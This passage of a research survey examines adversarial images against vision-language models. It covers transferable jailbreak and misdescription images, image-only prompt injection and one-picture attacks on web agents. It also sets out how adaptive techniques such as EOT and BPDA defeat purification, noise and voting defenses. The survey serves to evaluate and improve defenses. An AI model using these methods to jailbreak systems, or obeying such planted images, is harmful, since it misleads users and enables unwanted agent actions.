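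The effect on closed models was much smaller. The researchers tested three small commercial models on a milder set of requests and counted how often each complied.

| Model | No attack | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 22.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

The average rose from 20 to 32 percent, so most of the successes were requests that the models might have granted without any attack. The image may not account for all of the other 12 percentage points, because the method also rewords the request. When Cui and colleagues sent only text, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 91.2 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 92.9 percent with the image. But on Qwen-VL-Chat, the image raised compliance from 10.4 to 71.9 percent.

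The perturbation is also visible as shapes that resemble letters, so a person who saw the image would notice something odd. This doesn't stop a user who wants to jailbreak their own assistant. None of the three closed models was among the strongest of its time, and larger open models were harder to jailbreak in this way.

Transfer works much better when the attacker only wants the model to describe the wrong picture. The Attack-Bard photographs that misled o1-v were an early example, and Zhao and colleagues obtained high success rates on several newer closed models. Jia, Qin and colleagues ran a larger test in August 2026 (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*), with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model and a budget of 16/255. Each model gave a short description of the altered picture, and the attack counted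 as a success if GPT-4o rated that description at least 0.5 similar to the model's description of the target picture.

The attack succeeded 81.2 percent of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5, and 55.7 to 61.4 percent on the three versions of GPT-5.6. Jia and colleagues also ran the attack by Zhao and colleagues on the same five models, using stand-ins they chose themselves. That attack averaged 41.7 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for their own. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant model, the two older attacks they tried succeeded only about 25 percent of the time. A low success rate for an older transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a newer one.

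The same researchers tested six fixed ways of cleaning up an image before the model reads it, such as compressing it or smoothing each pixel with its neighbors. On six slightly older commercial models, these reduced the attacks' average success rate from 85.5 to 68.8 percent. The best of them, a learned purification method called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7 percent. Such a step would help a developer somewhat, but most of the attacks would still succeed.

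These percentages depend a lot on the choice of pictures. The clean-up test used only 100 pairs per model. On the full 1,000 pairs, the undefended rate for the same six models was 75.0 percent, and two rival attacks also scored about ten points lower there. The small set evidently contained easier pairs, so a success rate from 100 images can be misleading.

Some of these images still fool models when uploaded in the ordinary way. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows replies from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their normal browser interfaces. In one case, all three described a picture of a panda as a dog. These examples are illustrations and don't show how often the attack succeeds. Resistance also varies between model generations. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models harder to mislead than the small GPT-4.1 models in a test that altered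 both a picture and its caption.

### Shared encoders

The success of these misleading images seems to contradict the explanation by Gupta and colleagues. If each model has its own private format for pictures, no optimized image should transfer well. Both findings may be correct if the attacker's goal determines which part of the model the attack has to exploit.

Image encoders learn from similar collections of captioned pictures, and all of them have to distinguish a dog from a panda. An image that several open encoders treat as a dog probably has features that most encoders associate with dogs. A closed model's own projector then translates "dog" correctly into that model's format. A jailbreak image has no such shared meaning. It has to make one particular language model comply through one particular projector, and another model's projector disrupts that effect. A finding by Gupta and colleagues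 supports this reading. Models with different projectors but the same language model had very similar representations of an image by the final layer, so the content survives even though the vectors differ before that.

The attacker's job is easier still if the target uses an encoder that anyone can download. Zini and colleagues, who attack only the encoder, point out that one encoder can serve a whole family of models. If its weights are identical, an image computed on the encoder alone produces the same altered vectors in every model that contains it, so the attacker never has to load the language model, however large it is. In the largest Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder makes up only 0.9 percent of the parameters.

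Altering the vectors doesn't guarantee the answer the attacker wants. At a budget of about 13/255, Zini and colleagues changed the description in at least 93 percent of cases on all four open models they tried. Making a model describe a chosen, unrelated picture was much harder. With budgets up to four times as large, the best success rates were between 25 and 47 percent for three of the models and 2 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision. They attacked each model through its own encoder and tested no closed models, so their results don't measure transfer.

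This also explains why a shared encoder made no difference in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues. They optimized each image to make the whole model output harmful text, so the image also depended on the parts after the encoder. The advantage of having the encoder shrinks if a developer keeps training its own copy, because the attacker then has only an approximation of it. Closed developers rarely disclose which encoder they use or what they started from, which is one reason attackers optimize their images on several open encoders at once.

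### What the laboratories report

Only the developer of a closed model can run a white-box attack on it. The developer could therefore publish how often PGD succeeds at a stated budget, which outsiders can only guess from the results of transfer attacks.

The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its one lower score, on hate, was not a statistically significant drop. The section doesn't mention images optimized with gradients. A model could score perfectly on this test and still describe a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, because that reply isn't disallowed.

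The card's robustness section covers adaptive attackers, which hold long conversations with the model and adjust to its replies, and instructions planted in third-party content. GPT-6 Astra resisted the planted instructions 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor.

Anthropic's published tests have a similar emphasis. The summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and prompt injection under agentic safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with an additional safeguard switched on. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts.

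Anthropic says it protects browser agents with classifiers that scan untrusted content for commands hidden in text, deceptive buttons and "manipulated images", though it adds that no browser agent is immune. Such a classifier might catch an instruction written into a picture, and perhaps some optimized images that act as instructions, but an image that the model simply mistakes for a different one contains no command to find.

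## How randomness hides gradients without removing the weakness

A warning in the prompt or a longer chain of thought doesn't change the attacker's pixels. Other defenses change the image before the model reads it, for example by adding noise, rotating it slightly, blacking out random pixels or compressing it. Some do this several times and take a vote over the answers. These defenses often score well against PGD, but a good score can mean either that few images still fool the model or that such images remain and gradients no longer lead the attacker to them.

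### Three kinds of gradient masking

PGD needs to know which way to move each pixel value. A defense causes gradient masking when it makes the gradients useless for this without removing the images that fool the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defense can do so:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the defense has no usable slope. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and occasionally causes a jump.
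- **Stochastic gradients** differ from run to run because the defense makes random choices. One run gives the slopes for one random draw, and the next draw will be different.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when the defense passes the image through a network many times in a row, as diffusion purification does. The slopes multiply along the way and can become too small or too large to use.

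"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The attacks cut ImageNet accuracy to 0 percent for two of them, one that randomly resized and padded each image and one that applied transformations such as JPEG compression. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it did not rely on masking, and it kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

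When a defense shatters gradients, the attacker can compute them using a smooth approximation of the faulty step, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Random defenses require a different method.

### Averaging over the random draws

An attacker who knows how the defense makes its random choices can look for an image that works on average across them, without having to predict any particular choice.

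Let t be the random transformation, and let f(t(x)) be the log probability of the attacker's target text once the model has read the transformed image. Suppose the defense tosses a coin to choose between two transformations, t₁ and t₂. The average is then ½ f(t₁(x)) + ½ f(t₂(x)). The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so the slope of this average is half of one slope plus half of the other. The same reasoning works for any number of transformations, as long as the image does not affect which one the defense draws:

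∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ f(tᵢ(x)).

E stands for the average over all draws. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws n transformations at each PGD step, computes a gradient through each, and updates the input using the mean gradient.

The number of draws matters a great deal. Suppose the randomness adds noise to each slope that is typically ten times as large as the slope itself. One draw then gives the right sign only 54 percent of the time. Averaging n draws divides the noise by √n, so with 100 draws the noise is as large as the slope, and with 400 it is half as large. The last column of the table applies this to the earlier toy example, where a full step of 8/255 with perfect knowledge of the slopes raised the log-odds by 10.6.

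| Draws averaged | Slopes with the right sign | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 84% | 7.3 |
| 400 | 98% | 10.1 |

The calculation assumes a single large step and normally distributed noise that is independent across pixel values. An attacker who takes many small steps, with a new draw each time, gets some of the averaging from the steps themselves, because the errors partly cancel while the true slope keeps moving the input in the same direction.

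With 100 draws at each of 500 steps, EOT needs 50,000 forward and backward passes instead of 500. But the attacker runs these passes only once per image, whereas a defense that runs the model several times must do so for every image that any user submits.

EOT can also fail because the defense works. If no image within the budget succeeds on most random draws, the randomness has made the model more robust, and averaging over more draws won't help the attacker. A failed attack alone doesn't show whether this is the reason.

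Each try gets a new random draw, so repeated tries help the attacker, as they also did in the circuit-breaker re-test. An image that works on only 10 percent of draws has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of working at least once in 20 independent tries. A user who wants to jailbreak an assistant can resend the image. A third party who puts it on a web page gets a new draw with each visitor's assistant.

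### Voting over masked copies

A vote makes retrying much less useful. Suppose the defense makes ten randomized copies of the image, and the attack has to succeed on at least six of them. If it succeeds on each copy 10 percent of the time, it wins the vote about once in 7,000 tries, and 20 tries give it a 0.3 percent chance. But if the attacker uses EOT to raise the success rate per copy to 70 percent, a single try has an 85 percent chance of winning the vote.

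Voting over noisy copies began with image classifiers. According to *PDA* (2026), it then spread to language models, where SmoothLLM alters random characters in the prompt, and more recently to vision-language models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, designed SmoothVLM for attacks that change one patch of the image without limit. It works as follows:

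1. The system makes several copies of the image and blacks out a random share of the pixels in each, such as 10 percent.
2. The vision-language model answers for every copy.
3. A second language model judges whether each answer matches what the attacker wanted.
4. The system takes the majority verdict and returns a random answer from the majority.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 300 images whose patches had all fooled the undefended model. With ten copies, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 stayed below 5 percent. Across the two models tested, the answers recovered the original picture's content 67 to 95 percent of the time. Stopping the attack required less masking than recovering the content did, because an answer can be wrong without being the one the attacker wanted.

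The judge in step 3 compares each answer with the attacker's target text. That works in an experiment, but a real defender doesn't know the target and would need some other way to sort the answers.

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the defense succeeds. It assumes that a patch nearly always stops working once masking removes a certain share of its pixels. They observed this in the attacks they tested, but a patch optimized to survive masking might behave differently. The formula therefore shows only that voting makes attacks rarely succeed when they are fragile in this way.

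They therefore tried EOT themselves, optimizing patches while averaging over random masks. The success rates were extremely low, and the loss never fell to the level the attack needed. They suggest that controlling a whole sequence of words is much harder than changing a single label, which is plausible. They also argue that EOT would make the attack at least ten times as slow and therefore intractable. This is less convincing, since they say an ordinary attack takes about half an hour on one GPU. Ten times that is five hours, which is feasible for many attackers.

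A failed EOT attack does not prove that a defense is robust. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) found this with small image classifiers in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*. They chose four random defenses whose developers had already tested them with EOT, and two defenses without randomness. All six made the attacker's loss very uneven, so the slope at one image was a poor guide to the slope at a nearly identical image. They therefore also averaged the gradient over many slightly noisy versions of the current image.

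A random defense called WCA kept 58.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ordinary PGD with 100 steps, but 37.6 percent against the new attack. That attack averages over both the defense's random draws and neighboring images, so the drop isn't due to the neighbors alone. But the accuracy of k-WTA, which makes no random choices, also fell, from 48.2 to 30.7 percent. The same kind of averaging might help against random masking, where PGD on a vision-language model may also be getting stuck.

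A more important limitation here is that SmoothVLM mainly addresses patches. According to its paper, it "remains vulnerable" to attacks that change the whole image by a limited amount, including the faint perturbations used in most of the experiments described so far.

### Tests on image-only prompt injection

A more recent test did use perturbations of that kind, and SmoothVLM performed very well in it. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered images, with an average budget of 16/255, so that the model answered a different question from the one the user had asked. For example, the user asks whether there is any cutlery in the picture, and the model replies as if asked which animal it shows. The researchers computed the images on one open model, MiniGPT4 with Llama 2, and tried them on that model and four others.

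Without a defense, the attack on photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection, succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against each of the five models. The table shows the average success rate across the five models with each defense. TextVQA consists of pictures that contain text.

| Defense | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
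| Small random rotation | 17.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| JPEG compression | 9.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Partial views of the image with a corrective prompt (DPS) | 29.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% |

The attack was not adaptive to most of these defenses. Yang and colleagues optimized each image by averaging over six versions of it: the original and copies that they had scaled, rotated, brightened or darkened, blurred, or made noisy. This limited form of EOT was meant to help the attack survive ordinary handling, and it did not include masking, JPEG compression or a vote. The images held up better against rotation and resizing, which the attacker had partly prepared for, than against JPEG or SmoothVLM. This is consistent with preparation helping the attack, although masking and compression may also do more damage to a perturbation.

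In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke two of the defenses in the 2026 table, random resizing and JPEG compression. Attacks that accounted for these defenses reduced image classifiers' accuracy to 0 percent. The moderate success rates in the table may therefore reflect a weak attack more than strong defenses.

JPEG compression can sharply weaken one attack and hardly affect another, even when neither attack has been shown to target it. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), a jailbreak image succeeded 92 percent of the time on Qwen-VL. JPEG compression and blurring brought the rate down sharply, but mild noise left it fairly high. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack on robot-control models stayed effective under JPEG compression, noise and fewer brightness levels, at every strength tested.

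### When noise holds up against EOT

The best evidence for random noise as a defense comes from Malik and colleagues. They added random noise to each image just before LLaVA, with its ordinary encoder, processed it. Under their stronger attack, the noise raised the model's scores from close to zero to about the level of models with adversarially trained encoders. Scores on clean images changed little.

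The gains remained substantial even when the attacker accounted for the noise by using EOT, which averages the loss over several noisy versions of the image. The range of noise in those versions covered the range the defense used.

Noise could not have helped like this in the toy example, where random changes of 8/255 moved the log-odds by about 0.02, compared with 10.6 for the attack. Unlike the toy model, a real network is nonlinear, so an optimized image can depend on a very particular combination of pixel values that stops working when noise disturbs it.

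Malik and colleagues found signs of this in the encoder's vectors. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between attacked and clean versions of an image rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise, so the noise moved the attacked image's vector back towards the original. In their robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so there was little to correct and noise hardly changed it.

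They still say the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they recommend noise only as a practical defense against attackers with less knowledge. That is a sensible reading of their result. A stronger attack might use more draws, more steps or a better starting point. Averaging over neighboring images, as Eustratiadis and colleagues did, would probably add little, because EOT against noise on the image already does nearly the same thing.

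Both EOT tests on vision-language models described here, for SmoothVLM and for added noise, come from researchers who were proposing or studying the defense. Neither test broke the defense. Attacks from an independent group with a reason to succeed would be a harder test, as they were for the 2018 defenses.

### What a smoothing certificate proves

Noise can also do more than hide gradients. With randomized smoothing, a developer can prove that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the system's decision, no matter what the attacker knows or how long the attack runs.

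The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, sorts the model's answers into classes, and takes the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gives that class. If p is above one half, the decision stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7 percent, R is 1.0.

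The formula works because the decision depends on a cloud of noisy images. Changing the original image by a length d moves the cloud by d, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the change lowers p by d/σ standard deviations. The majority holds until p falls to one half, which happens when d reaches R.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and up to 10,000 noisy copies per image. Nobody can measure p exactly, so the paper used a lower bound that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, that bound is about 99.93 percent, which gives a radius of about 1.6 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

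A radius of 1.6 is small compared with the attacks in the rest of the literature. Changing all 338,688 values of a 336 × 336 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length about 18. Spread over every value, a perturbation of length 1.6 changes each by only about 0.7 brightness steps, less than the smallest change a stored image can have. The radius doesn't cover patches either, since turning just three pixel values from black to white has a length of 1.7. An image outside the radius may still be safe, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

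Majority voting also works poorly for long answers. A classifier with ten labels can easily produce a majority, but a model will rarely write the same paragraph about two noisy copies of a photograph, even when both descriptions are right. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible 50-token answers, and if each counts as its own class, almost every vote ends without a majority.

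Seferis and colleagues get around this by grouping the answers. A robot's answers can be a short list of commands, such as opening the gripper. For other uses, a second language model can group answers that mean the same, or label each one harmful or harmless. They tested the harmful-or-harmless labels, with Gemma 2 as the judge, on images paired with harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. The certificate then covers only the label, so the model could still describe a panda as a dog. It also doesn't cover changes to the written request, which stays fixed. They could not certify the model for one of the requests they show in detail, because most of its answers were harmful even without an attack.

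The certificate also takes a lot of compute. On four A100 GPUs, up to 50 noisy copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 cut the average radius roughly in half. Noise with σ = 0.5 obscures much of the picture, which may not matter when the model is refusing a harmful request but would matter when it is reading small print.

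The judge can make mistakes as well. If it mislabels a fraction ε of answers at random, and a fraction q of the noisy copies appear harmless, the true fraction is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 90 percent and ε = 5 percent, p is 94 percent, so using q in place of p only makes the radius smaller than it needs to be. This assumes the judge makes both kinds of error equally often. If it regularly accepts a certain kind of harmful answer, the system can certify that answer as harmless.

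## How search and multi-step pipelines hide gradients and add targets

Random defenses give the attacker noisy gradients. Other systems include steps with no useful gradient, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one, looking up documents, calling a tool, or revising their work many times. These steps often improve ordinary performance and can make PGD fail. But attackers have ways around a missing gradient, and each added component that processes the image gives them another target.

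### Steps that have no useful slope

Suppose a system samples eight answers, and a scorer rates the best one 0.91 and the runner-up 0.84. Changing a pixel by one brightness step might move each score by 0.0001, which leaves the ranking and the system's choice the same. The gradient of that choice is therefore zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow. If many small changes add up until the runner-up overtakes the leader, the output switches all at once, but the gradient is zero right up to the switch and doesn't predict it.

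Retrieval has the same property, because the system passes on only the few documents most similar to the input, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which documents those are. The query or line of code that a model writes to call a tool also stays the same under most tiny changes.

Long chains of computation make gradients vanish or explode. Over 50 rounds, a slope of 0.8 per round multiplies to about 0.000014, and a slope of 1.2 to about 9,100. These products apply only to tiny changes in the input, so a larger change within the attacker's budget may still alter the result.

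### How attackers get around them

Attackers can handle steps like these with BPDA, the smooth approximation that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced. The attacker runs the defender's system forward unchanged and uses the approximation only to compute the gradient.

Let g be the step without a useful slope and f the rest of the model, so that the system computes f(g(x)). The true slope is f′(g(x)) · g′(x), which is useless if g′(x) is zero or doesn't exist. BPDA uses the slope of a smooth stand-in h instead:

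slope ≈ f′(g(x)) · h′(x).

Many defenses clean up an image without changing it much, so g(x) ≈ x. In that case h can return its input. The slope of h is then 1, so the attacker uses f′(g(x)) alone.

For example, suppose a defense rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Red values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so the true slope is zero. But the model still has a slope at 112. If that slope is positive, BPDA keeps raising the original value, and at 121 the rounded value jumps to 128. The attacker has used three of the eight permitted brightness steps to change the model's input by 16.

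The approximate slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker also has to keep the real g in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely.

An attacker could replace a choice among answers with an average that weights higher-scoring answers more, because the weights change smoothly with the scores. If a tool returns text, the attacker can hold that text fixed for a few PGD steps and then run the tool again.

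BPDA becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. An attacker may reasonably treat one light clean-up as if it did nothing, but that approximation may fail for 40 rounds of optimization. Against some of these defenses, the attacker can avoid the optimization loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

The simplest alternative is a transfer attack, which optimizes the image against the undefended model and ignores the added steps. A search over answers can still only choose among those the model generates, so an image that corrupts nearly all of them leaves few good ones to choose.

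### Nine defenses that optimized at test time

The clearest precedent comes from image classifiers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) retested nine defenses that run an iterative computation for every image they classify. Some alter the image before classifying it, and others adjust the classifier's internal values. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported.

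The table covers the eight defenses tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. It gives accuracy under attack, so higher numbers are better for the defender. The last column compares each defense's running time with that of the same classifier without the defense.

| What the defense does | Reported | Found | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
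| Adjusts the image until altered copies of it give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one corrective step toward a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Pushes the image away from all labels at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
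| Adds a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Makes the image look clean to an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

The last four defenses in the table weakened classifiers that were already fairly robust. Three of the four losses are two points or less, so it may be safer to conclude that these defenses added nothing than that they did harm. The table's fourth defense neither helped nor hurt.

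The first defense did add robustness, since its classifier alone scored zero under attack. But 33.7 percent is far below what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10, and the defense multiplies the running time by 176. The developers had attacked it with BPDA, which approximates gradients, even though every step already had a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues used the true gradients and averaged them over 200 random draws per step.

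The defense that raises the classifier's confidence is an almost pure example of gradient masking. It changes the image to increase the classifier's confidence in whatever label it has already chosen. This can't correct a wrong label, but it flattens the gradients and scores that attacks rely on. Croce and colleagues therefore used an attack that needs only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Under this attack, accuracy was 66.6 percent both with and without the defense.

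The slowest defense took 518 times as long as the classifier alone. To attack it, they modified BPDA to average the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final cleaned-up image. This steers the whole process toward a wrong label. The defense's developers had tested it with a single-step attack on the undefended classifier.

Some original tests overstated robustness because AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model. If a tester runs it on a robust classifier and passes the results to the defended system, many of the "attacked" images are clean. For the defense with the stable layer, this procedure gave 60.9 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52.2 percent when Croce and colleagues transferred fully optimized images, whether or not they had fooled the robust classifier.

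The ninth defense adjusts values inside the network and was tested at a perturbation limit of only 2/255. It kept 34.5 percent accuracy against an attack that ignored the defense. PGD with BPDA, also using 20 steps, reduced that to 9.5 percent, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6 percent. The attack needed only a rough approximation of the inner optimization's gradient, although the developers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because this gradient was too hard to compute.

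### Wrong gradients in diffusion purification

Even when a long pipeline has a usable gradient, the tester may compute it incorrectly. Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps, using a network trained to turn noise into natural pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise.

The exact gradient depends on the results of every step, and storing them all can take more memory than a graphics processor has. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most papers on this type of defense therefore treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. The evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known of these defenses, approximated the full gradient, but *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found that method flawed too.

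Checkpointing avoids the memory problem by saving the intermediate images and recomputing each step during the backward pass. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found mistakes in every earlier implementation of it for diffusion purification. Rounding, for example, could make the forward and backward passes run the network at slightly different points in the process. Other implementations left out some of the ways the image affects the result.

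An attack with correct gradients and only ten steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.1 percent, down from a previously reported 62.1 percent. Both figures come from purifying each attacked image once, so the difference isn't due to stricter scoring.

Accuracy fell further, to 17.2 percent, when an attack counted as successful if any of ten purified copies fooled the classifier. This stricter count allows for an attacker who resubmits the same image. Taking the majority label over the ten copies raised accuracy to 39.5 percent. Against BPDA, the same majority vote appeared to keep 72.3 percent, almost 33 points more, which shows how badly a crude stand-in can do on a long chain.

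The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide generation. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original test therefore missed the only path through which the image affects the answer, and reported 92.7 percent accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found 2.7 percent when they counted an attack as successful if even one of 128 copies was misclassified. Much of that drop could come from the counting rule, but accuracy was only 25.8 percent under a majority vote.

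They also cut the accuracy of DiffPure's majority vote to at most 3.1 percent with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels. The attack limits how different the image looks but not how much each pixel can change, so this result isn't directly comparable with the others.

### The same gap in newer vision-language defenses

Researchers have since built similar defenses for CLIP, used as a classifier that picks the best of several short captions for a picture. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), the usual test attacks CLIP alone and then adds the defense. *FPT-Noise* (2025) likewise assumes that the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defense.

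*T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on its own defense and two others. Each defense makes 63 altered copies of the image. To make the predictions more confident, R-TPT then optimizes the vectors of the text prompt, TTP optimizes a border around the image, and T-VSS optimizes a shift in the image's vector. The table gives accuracy on a dataset of flower photographs for two CLIP image encoders, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and an older convolutional network (ResNet-50).

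| Defense | ViT, attacker unaware | ViT, attacker aware | ResNet, attacker unaware | ResNet, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 44.6% | 0.0% | 51.9% | 25.8% |
| TTP | 47.2% | 0.9% | 35.2% | 1.5% |
| T-VSS | 50.6% | 4.0% | 54.0% | 40.1% |

The aware attacker computed gradients through the random copies and the defense's own optimization. On the vision transformer, this removed almost all the protection from every defense, including the one that tailors the prompt to each image. T-VSS held up much better on the ResNet, but the attacks there were weaker. The paper's standard settings are 1/255 and seven steps for the ResNet, compared with 4/255 and 100 steps for the transformer.

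Accounting for the defense lowered accuracy more than using a stronger standard attack did. When Jang and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack but still did not account for the defense, accuracy on the transformer fell by only about five points for both R-TPT and T-VSS.

Their paper also reports a suspicious result. A rival defense called DBD scored 90.4 percent on clean images and 98.8 percent on attacked ones when tested with another CLIP encoder on photographs of everyday objects. An attack shouldn't make images easier to recognize. A likely explanation is that PGD had pushed each image directly away from its correct label, so the direction of the change revealed that label. An attacker who knew about DBD could avoid revealing it.

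Two other papers report better results. *ATAC* (2025) claims "nontrivial robustness" for a CLIP defense even under adaptive attacks. *PDA* tests a defense that combines a vision-language model's answers to several versions of the text. Under an EOT attack on the whole procedure, the defense's accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, fell only from 75 percent to between 70 and 74 percent.

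The *PDA* result may partly reflect a weak attack. Without any defense, the model still answered 39 percent of the questions correctly under PGD at 8/255. In the comparison by Wang, Xie and colleagues, ordinary LLaVA scored zero on questions about photographs at the same budget. The models and tests differ, but an attack that leaves an undefended model this accurate can't show much about a defense.

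### Best of eight, with an accurate or a corrupted scorer

So far, the extra steps have mostly made attacks harder to compute. But a search can help an attacker, because its result depends on the scorer as well as the model that writes the answers.

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers are bad, meaning that they do what the attacker wants. A system that returns one answer is wrong 10 percent of the time. Now let it draw eight answers independently and return the one with the highest score. An accurate scorer picks a bad answer only if all eight are bad:

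0.1⁸ = 0.00000001, or once in 100 million tries.

If an attacked image makes the scorer prefer bad answers, a single bad candidate is enough:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, or 57 percent of the time.

The same search can therefore remove nearly all the risk or multiply it by almost six. Drawing more answers strengthens both effects. With 32 answers to choose from, a corrupted scorer picks a bad one 97 percent of the time.

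The search can do harm even if the scorer fails only some of the time. If the image corrupts the scorer on a fraction c of tries and the scorer is accurate on the rest, the system returns a bad answer about 0.57 × c of the time. That exceeds the original 10 percent once c is above roughly 18 percent.

An accurate scorer also becomes less useful if the attack works well on the writing model. If each answer independently has a 70 percent chance of being bad, all eight are bad 5.8 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because the candidates come from the same altered visual tokens and tend to go wrong together.

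Given these numbers, it matters what the scorer reads. If it reads only the text of each answer, the attacker's pixels can affect it only through that text, but it can't tell whether "a dog" correctly describes the picture. To judge that, it has to see the image, which lets the attacker target it too.

### Web agents with one altered image

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in agents that use shopping sites, classified ads and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change only their own picture, which takes up less than 5 percent of the screenshot. They can change each pixel value by at most 16/256. Their goals include making the agent report a false color or price, add an item to the cart, or leave a comment.

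The researchers wrote 200 such tasks, based on ones the best available agent could complete without interference. They started each agent on the page with the altered picture, so the attack success rates don't account for the chance that an agent would never see it.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o chose the actions and received captions from a smaller open model to help it. Because the captioner's weights were public, an attacker with no access to GPT-4o's weights could run PGD against the captioner instead. The altered picture made the captioner write the attacker's text 92 percent of the time, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31 percent of tasks. Without captions, the attacker had to optimize images against public CLIP models and transfer them to GPT-4o, which succeeded only 10 percent of the time.

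Wu and colleagues traced such effects by drawing each agent as a graph. The nodes are components, such as the captioner and the model that chooses actions, and the arrows are the outputs that pass between them. Each arrow's value is the highest attack success rate that its content could cause if the attacker changed nothing further along. In their example, 80 percent of captions carry the attacker's goal and the next model follows captions half the time, so the arrow into that model has the value 0.8 and the arrow out of it 0.4. A component that lowers the value makes the agent more robust. A new component that reads the attacker's picture adds another arrow from the environment, with the value 1.

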